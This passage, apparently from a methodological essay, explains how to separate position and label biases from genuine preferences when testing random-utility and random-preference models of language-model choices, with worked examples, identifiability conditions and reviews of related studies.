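v(x) = u(x) + β(position of x) + γ(letter of x)

The probability of choosing x is exp(v(x)) divided by the sum of exp(v(y)) over the menu. Only differences in v affect this probability, so the experimenter can set one position constant and one letter constant to zero. A menu of n options then requires 2(n − 1) bias parameters, or six for four options.

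The random-utility chooser in the opening section has utilities of 0.85 for the poem, 0 for the bug and −0.41 for the summary. Suppose the first position adds 0.5 to an option's utility and the letter A adds 0.3. With letters in alphabetical order, the summary wins 31% of the time when it comes first and 10% when the poem comes first and the summary last. We can estimate only the total advantage of 0.8 from these data, because the first option is always labeled A. Estimating the two effects separately requires the crossed lettering described earlier.

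Position effects can grow with menu length, so a test that adds an option needs separate position constants and rotations for each menu size.

### Which designs identify the bias

Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for separating a constant bias from the utilities. It uses a matrix with one row per question and one column per item. Each row has 1 for the first-listed item, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, and a final column of ones represents the bias. With N items, the data identify both the utilities and the bias if and only if this matrix has rank N.

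In other words, the questions must connect all the items, and there must be no set of item scores that puts the first-listed item exactly one point above the second in every question. If there were, adding those scores to the utilities and subtracting 1 from the bias would leave every prediction unchanged, so the bias and the utilities would be indistinguishable.

Cai and colleagues also give a version of the identifiability condition that the experimenter can check by hand. The experimenter follows a closed loop of questions, adding 1 for each step from a first-listed item to a second-listed one and subtracting 1 for each step the other way. The bias is identifiable if at least one loop has a nonzero total. In the table, (a, b) means that a is listed first.

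| Questions | Scores that imitate the bias | Loop total | Bias identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, a), (t, b), (t, c) | t = 1, others 0 | No loop | No |
| (a, b), (b, c) | a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 | No loop | No |
| (a, b), (b, c), (a, d), (d, c) | a = 2, b = d = 1, c = 0 | 0 | No |
| (a, b), (b, c), (a, c) | None | 1 | Yes |
| (a, b), (b, c), (c, a) | None | 3 | Yes |
| (a, b), (b, a) | None | 2 | Yes |

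The first row is a common design in which a target task always comes before its rivals. If the target wins often, the model may prefer it or may just favor the first position. The third row has a loop, but its steps cancel.

The loop total also determines how precisely the bias can be estimated. With 100 answers per question and choice rates near 50%, the standard error of the bias is 0.35 for the fourth row, 0.12 for the fifth and 0.14 for the swapped pair.

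#### A mixture disguised as a lean

The fourth and fifth designs still assume that a single utility governs all three pairs. If the chooser is a mixture of personas, the estimated bias can be badly wrong.

A bias term can hide the earlier mixture of three equal groups with the orderings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Without a position effect, the log-odds are 0.69 for a over b, 0.69 for b over c and −0.69 for a over c. If the experimenter asks (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c) and fits a bias term, the estimated bias is 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.08. Subtracting it leaves log-odds of −1.39, −1.39 and −2.77, and the first two sum to the third, as a single utility requires. The experimenter would then infer both a single utility that ranks c above b above a and a strong bias towards the first option.

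The model fits perfectly because it estimates three parameters (two utilities and a bias) from three rates. Asking the same pairs in both orders exposes the mistake, since swapping changes nothing and the estimated bias is zero. Using both orders gives six rates, so fitting the same three parameters leaves three degrees of freedom. One tests whether the log-odds add up, and the other two test whether the bias is the same on every pair.

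Estimating a constant position bias doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language-model judges in both orders, then simulated unbalanced data from five order-sensitive judges by keeping only 5% of comparisons in the reversed order. Predictions of human preferences became markedly worse when the statistical model omitted order but stayed stable when it included a bias term for each judge. This is good evidence that the method works for ranking items, but a test of random utility needs more swaps because a position bias that varies between pairs can look like a mixture of personas.

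Satisfying the rank condition doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. If a model picks the first option in every answer, the likelihood keeps rising as b grows, so b has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The condition also doesn't help with a bias tied to the item itself, such as a preference for longer texts. Cai and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) showing that such a bias can be impossible to separate from quality without additional comparisons designed for the purpose. Order bias is easier to separate because the experimenter can reorder the same options.

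### When the bias depends on the pair

A constant bias term is too simple if the bias depends on the type of material or on how close the options are, as it did in some of Buchanan and Foster's models.

Żatuchin's reanalysis shows how position effects can distort a measured preference. It tested whether models favour their own text over other models' text when each competes with a human version. In the raw data, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than those of other models, while Mixtral chose its own 12.1 points more often. After Żatuchin removed the items that position had decided, Llama chose its own 1.9 points more often and Mixtral 0.2 points more often.

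The lean might be stronger on some texts, or those texts might be closer in appeal to the human versions. Calculating the ratio of "first both times" to "second both times" for each source would help distinguish these explanations, because that ratio depends only on the lean.

#### A bias that varies with strength

Glickman lets the order effect vary with the average strength of the two competitors. The bias is α₀ + α₁ × (average strength), apart from a scaling factor, which is one more parameter than a constant bias needs. The motivation comes from chess, where strong players may make better use of the first move. Glickman calls the exploratory evidence for this advantage, from 11,802 games that ended in a win or loss, "less conclusive" than the evidence that stronger players draw more often.

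In the language-model experiments, how close the two options are in value matters more than their average value. Two excellent portfolios can be as close in value as two poor ones, though the two pairs have very different averages. A bias such as b₀ + b₁ × |u(x) − u(y)| captures this closeness more directly, and also has two parameters. With either version, if the formula is wrong, the errors remain concentrated in particular pairs, where they can look like a failure of random utility.

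#### A two-stage model

Arnaudo and colleagues use a two-stage model for a task in which a language model compares two cover letters, names the qualities on which they differ, and says which letter is stronger on each. In the first stage, the chance of mentioning a quality rises with the difference between the letters. Position enters only in the second stage, as a constant bias that affects which letter wins. If the first stage instead decided between content and position, this would be the position-driven tremble described earlier.

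The distinction matters when an experiment offers a "no preference" answer. In the classical version, which multiplies the first option's strength, this answer is most common when the lean and the preference cancel. With a lean of 0.49, the first option's utility must be 0.49 lower than the second's. In the two-stage version, "no preference" is most common when the options are equally good. An experimenter can compare the two versions by checking whether the rate of "no preference" changes when the options swap places.

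When Arnaudo and colleagues fitted a separate bias for each quality, the biases differed significantly, but the letters' scores hardly changed. The median change was 1% of the spread in scores, and 90% of the changes were below 5%. Because the order was random, an incorrect bias raised a letter's estimated score in some comparisons and lowered it in others, and the errors mostly cancelled over about 40 comparisons.

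A shared bias is therefore good enough for ranking cover letters. But the test of the two choice models depends on how well the utilities fit individual pairs, where errors don't cancel.

#### One bias per item or per pair

The most flexible model gives every pair its own bias and makes no assumption about how the bias varies across pairs. It needs every pair in both orders, because averaging a pair's log-odds over both orders removes the bias, as with the half-difference formula.

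Alternatively, coming first may help some items more than others. Each item then has one utility when listed first and another when listed second. Swapping the order can't show which utility is the "true" one, but averaging the log-odds over both orders gives the difference between the items' average utilities. These differences still add up along a chain of items, so we can still use them to test random utility.

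The table shows what each model costs with 50 items. There are 1,225 pairs and 2,450 choice rates, and the utilities use 49 parameters.

| Form of bias | Bias parameters | Degrees of freedom left | Of these, testing whether log-odds add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 1 | 2,400 | 1,176 |
| Varies with average strength | 2 | 2,399 | 1,176 |
| One per item | 50 | 2,351 | 1,176 |
| One per pair | 1,225 | 1,176 | 1,176 |

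The last column is the same in every row. Fitting a separate bias for every pair loses only the tests of the bias itself. A free tremble for every pair, by contrast, can absorb almost any failure of strong stochastic transitivity. A free bias must raise the log-odds in one order by as much as it lowers them in the other, so it can't absorb a failure that appears in both orders. If each pair is shown in only one order, a free bias can fit anything.

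Estimating the lean makes the preference estimate less precise. If the true log-odds are 1 and the lean is 2, estimating a separate lean for the pair takes 65% more answers to reach the same precision as when the lean is known in advance. With a lean of 0.5, it takes only 5% more. The increase is larger for strong leans because one of the two orders then produces nearly the same answer every time, which reveals little about the preference.

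When pairs appear in both orders, the safest default for this test is to fit a separate bias term for each pair. Also fitting a model with one bias term shared by all pairs shows whether this simpler model gives the same answer with a smaller margin of error.

### Correcting for a prior over letters

PriDe, a method from Zheng and colleagues (2024), saves queries by estimating the bias on a small sample of questions. It treats the probability of answering with a letter as proportional to a prior for the letter times a preference for the option it labels. Taking logarithms gives the same additive model as above.

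The experimenter first asks the sample questions with each option under every letter. Averaging the log-probabilities for each letter cancels the effect of the options and leaves the prior. Every other question then needs only one query, because the experimenter can divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If the prior for A over B is 70% and a model answers A 80% of the time, the corrected log-odds are 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which corresponds to choosing A 63% of the time.

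The method assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the content of the options. If the model has no letter bias on a given question, the correction turns a true rate of 80% into 63%, and collecting more answers won't fix this error. When the letters stay in alphabetical order, the prior also includes the effect of position.

Later measurements of order effects are evidence against the assumption, although they did not test PriDe itself. Arnaudo and colleagues labelled the essays A and B in the order shown, so their coefficient combines letter and position in the same way. They concluded that the bias depends on both the judge and the data set. It also differed between qualities within the cover-letter data. Gemma 4's lean was extreme on identical portfolios but mild on different ones, which is also evidence against the assumption.

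Small errors in the prior can affect a test of the choice models. Suppose the true log-odds are 0.2 for a over b, 0.2 for b over c and 0.4 for a over c. If the correction makes the last value too low by more than 0.2, it creates a false violation of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that value to be at least as large as each of the others. PriDe is therefore better suited to scoring exams, where a small error rarely changes the top answer, than to measuring close preferences.

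### A matching term for random preference

A random-preference model has no fixed utilities, so the experimenter cannot add a constant to them. But if each persona's preferences depend on one drawn number, the experimenter can instead shift the threshold at which a persona changes its choice.

Suppose each draw produces a level of risk aversion r, and a persona values a prize of x dollars at x raised to the power 1 − r. Between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, it takes the sure amount if

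3,000^(1−r) > 0.8 × 4,000^(1−r)

This holds when r is above 0.224. Dividing both winning chances by four leaves the threshold unchanged, as in the earlier scaling test.

Suppose r follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve, with centre 0.324 and scale 0.05. The log-odds of choosing the safer lottery are the centre minus the threshold, divided by the scale. With a threshold of 0.224, they are (0.324 − 0.224)/0.05 = 2, which gives a choice rate of 88%. A position effect can be added by lowering the threshold by 0.10 when the safer lottery comes first and raising it by 0.10 when it comes second. The log-odds then become 4 and 0, respectively.

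The table compares this chooser with a random-utility chooser that has a lean of 2. Without the lean, the random-utility chooser's log-odds would be 2 for the original pair and 0.5 for the scaled-down pair.

| Pair and order | Random preference with a threshold shift | Random utility with a lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original, safer lottery first | 98% | 98% |
| Original, safer lottery second | 50% | 50% |
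| Scaled down, safer lottery first | 98% | 92% |
| Scaled down, safer lottery second | 50% | 18% |

The signature remains in both models. As long as the experimenter compares the pairs in the same order, random preference predicts no change and random utility predicts a fall. Because r follows a logistic distribution here, the threshold shift has exactly the same effect on the log-odds as a constant bias. With another distribution, the log-odds gap between the orders would vary from pair to pair even if the threshold shift were constant.

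The two corrections differ on dominated options. In a random-utility model, a bias toward a position or label changes how often the chooser picks a dominated option. In a random-preference model, no level of risk aversion makes a persona prefer a dominated option, so there is no threshold for the bias to shift, and the model still needs a tremble to explain those choices.

Where the bias term enters the model is an assumption. Instead of shifting the threshold, the experimenter could add a fixed bonus to each persona's expected utility for the first lottery. But scaling down the chances of winning would then shrink the difference in expected utility between the lotteries and leave the bonus unchanged, so order would matter more in the scaled-down pair and the equal-rates prediction would fail. A bonus could also lead a persona to choose a slightly dominated lottery. Comparing the order gaps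 in the two pairs helps distinguish these versions, because the threshold shift predicts equal gaps.

Orderings of unrelated tasks have no single threshold. The closest equivalent is the enlarged set from the opening section, in which "poem, listed first" and "poem, listed second" are separate options and every persona ranks the first-listed version of each task above the second-listed version. For three tasks, this raises the number of possible orderings from 6 to 90. Six choice rates can't determine 90 weights, so the experimenter should test the limits that the orderings impose on the rates, such as the loop condition, instead of estimating the mixture.

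### Correcting only one model

A bias term improves the fit whenever a language model favours a position, regardless of what produces its preferences. If only one of the choice models being compared has the term, that model gains an advantage unrelated to persona mixtures or fixed utilities.

The next table shows how far each fitted model's log-likelihood is expected to fall below that of the true probabilities, using the two choosers above and 200 answers for each pair in each order. Lower numbers are better, and each extra unit means the data are about 2.7 times less probable under the model.

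| Fitted model | Chooser really has random preferences | Chooser really has random utility |
|---|---|---|
| Random preference with a threshold shift | 0 | 27 |
| Random utility with a bias term | 45 | 0 |
| Random preference, uncorrected | 144 | 214 |
| Random utility, uncorrected | 169 | 199 |

With both corrections, the right model wins by 45 in the first column and by 27 in the second. With neither, it still wins in this example, but by only 25 and 15. If the experimenter corrects only random utility, that model wins the first column by 99, although random preference is the right model there. If the experimenter corrects only random preference, it wins the second column by 172, where random utility is the right model.

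It is easy to make the mistake of adding a bias term only to the random-utility model, because standard software for paired comparisons already includes an order effect for that model. Giving both models the same number of parameters doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the random-preference model gets an extra persona instead of a bias term, it still predicts the same choice rate in both orders, so the extra parameter can't explain the difference between the rates observed in each order.

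## Comparing the two models with the corrections in place

A fair comparison gives both choice models the same corrections for position and label effects, then tests them on presentations that played no part in the fitting. The procedure has six steps:

1. Ask about every pair in both orders, with letters crossed and in several wordings, and record the presentation behind each answer.
2. Fit the random-preference model and the random-utility model under four treatments: no correction, an even-handed tremble, a position-driven tremble and a bias term.
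3. Drop every treatment that can't reproduce the gaps between the two orders with either model.
4. Compare the remaining fits on letters, orders and wordings left out of the fitting.
5. Simulate data from both models with the measured position and label effects, and count how often steps 2 to 4 pick the wrong one.
6. Accept a verdict only if the same model wins under every treatment that fits the order gaps, and the simulations rarely produce that verdict by mistake.

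Numbers below without a named source are invented for illustration.

### Eight fits

Fitting both choice models under each of the four treatments gives eight fits. The treatments predict different order gaps, where an order gap is an option's choice rate when it comes first minus its rate when it comes second.

| Treatment | Predicted order gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | None |
| Even-handed tremble | None |
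| Position-driven tremble | The same in percentage points on every pair |
| Bias term | The same in log-odds on every pair |

The last row holds for random utility with Gumbel noise. It holds for the matching threshold shift in random preference only if the thresholds follow a logistic distribution.

To check a fit, the experimenter subtracts the predicted gap from the observed gap on each pair, divides by the standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. With 60 pairs, a good fit usually gives a total between about 40 and 83. A much larger total means the fit doesn't match the observed gaps, and its result shouldn't count in the comparison even if it predicts the averaged choice rates well. If every treatment of the bias fails this check, the experimenter can let the bias depend on something measured in advance, or give each pair its own bias term.

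The fits without an order effect are still worth running. If the random-preference model fits better than the random-utility model without the correction but worse with it, the experimenter knows that the original result came from how the options were presented.

This comparison should leave out biases tied to the items themselves, such as a preference for longer texts. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), Bayesian models of language-model judges still return an estimate of such a bias, but that estimate only reflects what the analyst assumed beforehand.

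Refusals and unreadable answers also need counting separately for each order. Suppose a language model would split evenly between two options but refuses 40% of the time when it would have picked x. Discarding the refusals leaves 30 answers for x and 50 for y out of every 100 trials, so the model appears to choose y 62.5% of the time.

### Predicting unseen presentations

A model with more parameters nearly always fits its training data at least as well as one with fewer, so held-out data give a fairer test. The experimenter can score each fitted model by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed held-out answers. Higher scores are better, and giving each of two options a probability of one half scores −0.69.

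Most studies that hold out data leave out some pairs of items. That tests whether the utilities or orderings carry over to new pairs, but it can't show whether they carry over to new presentations. Suppose an experimenter uses three wordings, and the language model has a single ranking under each:

- wording 1: a, b, c
- wording 2: b, c, a
- wording 3: c, a, b

The pooled choice rates are 67% for a over b, 67% for b over c and 33% for a over c. A mixture of three equally common personas can produce exactly these rates. With 50 items instead of three, the mixture would also predict held-out pairs well, because every wording contributes equally to every pair.

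The mistake shows up when one wording is left out of the fit. A mixture fitted to wordings 1 and 2 predicts that a beats b 50% of the time, b beats c 100% of the time and a beats c 50% of the time. The actual rates under wording 3 are 100%, 0% and 0%. A real mixture of three personas, unaffected by wording, would give 67%, 67% and 33% under every wording.

Testing predictions across orders requires a different split of the data. The experimenter can hold out one order for a fifth of the pairs and predict the choices in that order from a position bias estimated on the other pairs. This bias should be either the same for all pairs or dependent on the strength of preference, because a separate bias can't be estimated for a pair seen in only one order. If both versions predict badly, the bias varies between pairs in some other way, and the final comparison should use a separate bias for each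 pair, with both orders in the fitting data and only wordings or letters held out.

The questions that remain for fitting must still satisfy the rank condition of Cai and colleagues, and most pairs should keep both orders.

The experimenter can fit the models to answers labelled A and B, then predict answers labelled K and T. The experimenter has to estimate the effect of the new letters from a few swapped pairs and leave those pairs out of the final score. The preferences should carry over unchanged.

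### Counting wrong verdicts in simulated data

Simulations estimate how often the procedure would pick the wrong model with the planned number of answers. The experimenter takes the best random-utility fit, adds the measured position and label effects, generates 1,000 artificial data sets with the same questions and sample sizes as the real one, and runs the analysis on each. The share of data sets in which the analysis favors random preference is the estimated error rate for a chooser with one utility. A second set of simulations, starting from the best random-preference fit, gives the rate of the opposite error. With 1,000 data sets, an estimated error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

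The earlier chooser has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and leans towards the first slot by 4 only when a is paired with c. In this example, the experimenter collects 100 answers per pair in each order and reports a mixture whenever strong stochastic transitivity fails by more than two standard errors.

| Simulated chooser | Mixture reported without correction | Mixture reported with a bias term for each pair |
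|---|---|---|
| One utility, lean on one pair | More than 95% of data sets | Almost never |
| Real mixture with the same average rates, no lean | More than 95% of data sets | More than 95% of data sets |

Without a correction, the test reports a mixture almost every time whether or not one exists, so its result carries no information about personas.

The simulated bias should vary between pairs as much as the measured bias does. In Żatuchin's reanalysis of choices between human and machine texts, leaving out the items where position decided the choice changed the results for individual combinations of writer and chooser by an average of 14.5 percentage points and a maximum of 42.4. However, the average difference between how often models chose their own text and other models' text changed only from −2.6 to −2.5 points. A simulation that gave every pair the average bias would miss most of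 the variation that creates false mixtures.

The simulations can also include position effects that don't match the fitted correction. If the data are generated with a tremble but analyzed with a bias term, how often the comparison favors the wrong model shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of correction.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose an option's choice rate is F when it comes first and S when it comes second, with n answers in each order. The standard error of the gap F − S is

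√(F(1 − F)/n + S(1 − S)/n)

Near an even split, the standard error is about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of answers per order. A standard error of 0.02 therefore requires 0.5/0.0004 = 1,250 answers per order, or 2,500 across both orders.

| Answers per order | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 percentage points |
| 400 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 1,250 | 2.0 percentage points |
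| 5,000 | 1.0 percentage point |

An experimenter can detect a gap as large as the 20 points in the opening example with 100 answers per order, but detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,250 per order. If the experimenter wants only the average gap over 25 similar pairs, 50 answers per order on each pair give the same precision. When the answer is a single letter, the experimenter can avoid sampling error by reading the token probabilities.

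Collecting more answers to one wording gives no information about other wordings, and the same holds for the order of the options. JEV nearly always repeated its choice when Denney and DiGiuseppe sent an identical request again, but reversing the order changed the winner in almost 9% of pairs.

Suppose the order gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four wordings and 1,250 answers per order for each, the average gap has a standard error of 5.1 points. With sixteen wordings and 100 answers per order for each, the standard error falls to 3.1 points, even though the total number of answers is less than a third as large. Once each wording has a rough estimate, adding wordings usually reduces the standard error more than collecting more answers for the existing ones.

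### The three-pair example resolved

The chooser in the simulation above has one fixed utility, but its averaged answers look like a mixture of personas. Between a and c, it picks option a 99.8% of the time when a comes first and 11.9% of the time when a comes second. Order makes no difference on the other two pairs.

An uncorrected model and an even-handed tremble both predict no gap on any pair, so neither can explain a gap of 88 points. A shared bias term or a shared position-driven tremble also fails, because it predicts a gap on all three pairs. That leaves a bias term or a position-driven tremble, with the size of either one differing between pairs.

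| Treatment | a over b | b over c | a over c | Strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | Fails |
| Bias term | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Holds |
| Position-driven tremble | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 | Holds |

The bias-term correction averages the log-odds of 6 and −2, which gives 2, or a choice rate of 0.88. If every trembling answer goes to the first slot, the tremble rate equals the gap in choice rates between the two orders, 0.878, and the corrected rate is 0.119/(1 − 0.878), or about 0.98. If some trembles go to the second slot instead, the corrected rate is higher. The order gap sets the rate of this tremble, so the experimenter can't adjust it to make a preferred model fit.

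Both treatments that fit the gaps remove the violation, so with either one, these answers give no reason to prefer a mixture of personas to a single utility. They don't rule out a mixture, since the corrected rates are also consistent with random preference.

The strength of the preference is less certain, since the log-odds of a over c are 2 with the bias term and 3.9 with the tremble. This difference matters for a test that assumes Gumbel noise, which requires the log-odds of a over b and b over c to add up to those of a over c. They do with the bias term (1 + 1 = 2) but not with the tremble. A verdict based on this stricter test would depend on which correction is used, so it would fail step 6.

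Sample size also matters, because the estimated log-odds are infinite if one option never wins. When a comes first, c wins only once in about 400 answers, so a run of 100 answers has a 78% chance of containing no win for c. With 1,250 answers, the chance falls to 5%.

### Evidence for several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues used a procedure close to the one above in their study of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. They tested strong stochastic transitivity and also compared a mixture of orderings with a single utility on the same data. They studied seven language models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

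The mixture model has up to five components, each with its own utilities, Gumbel noise and a tremble that picks either item with equal probability. For each answer, the mixture model first draws a component and then compares the two items using that component's utilities. The tremble represents answers presented as random picks, which some language models gave when they declined to judge a hard moral case.

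Chawla and colleagues divided the item pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the choice rates in the fifth. They compared the mixture with two single-utility models, one with a tremble and one without. The mixture predicted the held-out choice rates as well as or better than both single-utility models in most combinations of language model and task. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

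This is good evidence that a single utility with noise that favors neither option leaves out something systematic, because noise that was unrelated between pairs could not help a mixture predict pairs it was not fitted to. It is still unclear whether the extra orderings are personas.

#### Wordings and orders

The fits use the total number of wins on each pair, summed over both orders and all four wordings. These totals don't show any gap between the two orders, and the comparison includes neither a bias term nor a position-driven tremble. Of the eight fits above, the study covers the single utility with no correction, the single utility with an even-handed tremble, and the mixture with an even-handed tremble.

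Pooling answers across wordings can make an effect of wording look like a change of persona. If a language model had a different fixed utility under each of four wordings, its pooled choice rates would come from a mixture of four equally common orderings. That mixture would predict held-out pairs better than a single utility, even though no persona changed between answers to the same prompt.

The wordings make this more plausible. Two of the four assigned the model a role, such as a professional comedian with refined taste, so some of the extra orderings could come from personas that the prompt asked for. That would agree with earlier evidence that prompts can change preferences, but it wouldn't show that the unprompted model is a mixture.

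Order effects could also contribute. Averaging a constant position bias over both presentation orders usually produces choice rates that no single set of utilities fits exactly. A first-slot advantage that differs between items would also carry over from one pair to the next, so an extra ordering could capture part of it and improve the predictions.

Differences between wordings can't explain all of the inconsistency, because strong stochastic transitivity also failed within each wording and order. But those failures weren't consistently larger when the fit gave more orderings. The typical excess over what a single ranking would produce was 0.077 for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the fit gave only one ordering, and 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B on moral dilemmas, where it gave almost four.

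#### Letters

The study used random letters as identifiers, which stops a preference for one letter from helping the same item across all its pairs. In the published algorithm, however, each pair kept the same two letters in all eight presentations. The algorithm also seems to keep each letter with its item when the order changes. If so, neither swapping the order nor changing the wording would remove the effect of a letter preference within a pair.

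Suppose the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. If each letter stays with its option, and c's letter is more attractive than a's by 1.5, the log-odds for a over c fall to 0.5. The choice rates are then 73%, 73% and 62%, so strong stochastic transitivity fails in both orders. If the letters stayed with the slots instead, averaging over both orders would cancel the effect, but transitivity could still fail within one order.

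Chawla and colleagues say they controlled for label bias, but their appendix reports controls only for wording and order. It says each labelling could be analysed separately, but doesn't report doing so. The letters used as labels could therefore explain some of the failures of transitivity. They are a poor explanation for the better predictions, because the letters on one pair can't be used to predict the letters on another.

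#### What would settle it

DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering ranked Denver 41st of 50 cities by population, while two lower-weight orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from plural values. Comparing Denver's results for each prompt wording would show whether one prompt causes the confusion or it appears in repeated answers to the same prompt.

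They also checked their method on artificial data with one, two, three or five orderings. The method generally recovered the orderings well, but was less reliable with five orderings, very similar orderings or heavy noise. None of the artificial choosers had a position, letter or wording effect, so the check doesn't estimate the error rate that matters here, which is how often a single utility with such effects would be mistaken for several orderings.

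The existing design could answer most of these questions without new queries, provided the answers are stored separately for each presentation. An experimenter would refit both models with a position-driven tremble and with a bias term, then leave out one wording at a time. If the mixture still predicted best, and the same orderings appeared with similar weights under each wording, the case for personas would be much stronger. Until then, the study supports the claim that a single utility is too simple, but not the claim that the random-preference model is correct.

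### A test of the whole random-ordering family

A comparison between two models can't show that both are wrong. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) instead tested the entire random-ordering family. They gave GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash a numbered list of Apple Watches and asked them to choose one to buy.

The test used 18 watches. The menus included every pair, every set of three and 3% of the sets of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. Each language model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in a new random order each time, which gave 17.6 million answers per model.

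The test finds the set of choice rates in the random-ordering family closest to the observed rates and measures the distance between them. There are more than six quadrillion possible orderings of 18 watches, so Chang and colleagues developed faster methods that avoid listing them all. The calculation, including 10,000 resampled data sets to measure uncertainty, took about two minutes per language model, while existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

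| Language model | Distance from the family | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.4 | 11.9 to 14.8 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.2 | 5.5 to 9.0 | 0.000 |

The distance combines all the menus. If it were spread evenly across them, Luna's distance would equal moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek's would equal moving about 5. These departures are not trivial, although with so many answers even a trivial departure could produce a tiny p-value.

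#### Why the rejection counts against both models

Both choice models belong to the random-ordering family, as the opening section explained. Mixtures of noisy personas also belong to it, and any of these choosers stays in the family if we add a constant tremble that favors no option.

The rejection therefore rules out all of them as complete descriptions of the pooled answers. It is not evidence for either random preference or random utility over the other. Luna's larger distance also doesn't mean that Luna has more personas, since no number of personas would take it outside the family.

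Some part of the choice process must change with the menu in a way that no fixed distribution of preference orderings allows. The cause could be an attraction effect or, even though every list was in random order, a position effect.

#### What random order leaves behind

Random order gives every watch the same chance of coming first, but position still affects each answer. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) found a large position effect in models that, like JEV, return a decision directly. On questions whose answers form a scale, the models gave the same answer under two random orders for only 58% to 78% of items. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so most of the disagreement did not show up in the overall score.

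A position-driven tremble can violate regularity when options are shown in random order if its rate grows quickly enough with menu size, as the example with two and three options showed. With 18 watches, the violation can be small. If the rate is 2% with two watches and 30% with 18, a watch that no persona ever prefers is chosen 1% of the time in a pair (0.02/2) and 1.7% in the full list (0.30/18). This difference would be hard to see in one comparison, but a test that combines thousands of menus can detect it.

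Growth on this scale is plausible. Lin and colleagues inserted the correct answer at different points in lists of candidates and found that Llama 3.1 8B had more trouble recovering it from later positions, especially in longer lists. Combining answers from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in lists of 160 candidates. The effect may be a different size for watches.

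Even a constant position bias can cause a violation. Suppose a language model prefers watch x to watch y with log-odds of 2, and its bias adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever watch comes first. If the order is random, the model picks x 99% of the time when x comes first and 27% when y comes first, an average of 63%. Now suppose we add a third watch that the model almost never chooses.

| First-listed watch | x chosen from the pair | x chosen from all three |
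|---|---|---|
| x | 99% | 99% |
| y | 27% | 27% |
| The third watch | – | 88% |
| Average in random order | 63% | 71% |

In a third of the orders, the unwanted watch is in the favoured slot, and x then beats y because x has the higher utility. The share of x rises by eight points, although the utilities and the lean have not changed. A position effect can therefore produce a rejection even when the order is perfectly random.

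#### Separating the explanations

If the records include the order of each list, the existing answers can be used to test for a position effect. Without one, the first-listed watch should be chosen in 1/n of the answers from a menu of n watches, whatever the preferences, because each watch is equally likely to be listed first. For the full list, that is 5.6%. Plotting the actual rate against menu size would show whether a position effect exists and how it changes with menu size. The watches were also numbered from 1 in list order, so the actual rate would include any effect of the number itself.

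The 153 pairs test the family more cleanly because their menu size never changes. When the pairs are shown in random order, neither a constant tremble nor a constant lean can make a single noisy utility violate the triangle condition. A clear violation would therefore be harder to attribute to position, though a strong bias that varies between pairs could still cause one.

Chang and colleagues' method can also include types of chooser that follow no preference ordering. An experimenter could add a type that buys the cheapest watch from a short list and the first-listed watch from a long one, then measure how much closer the data are to the enlarged family than to the original. If a few such types removed most of the distance between the data and the family, position effects would be enough to explain the rejection. It would still be an open question whether random preference or random utility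 better describes the part of the answers that follows preferences.
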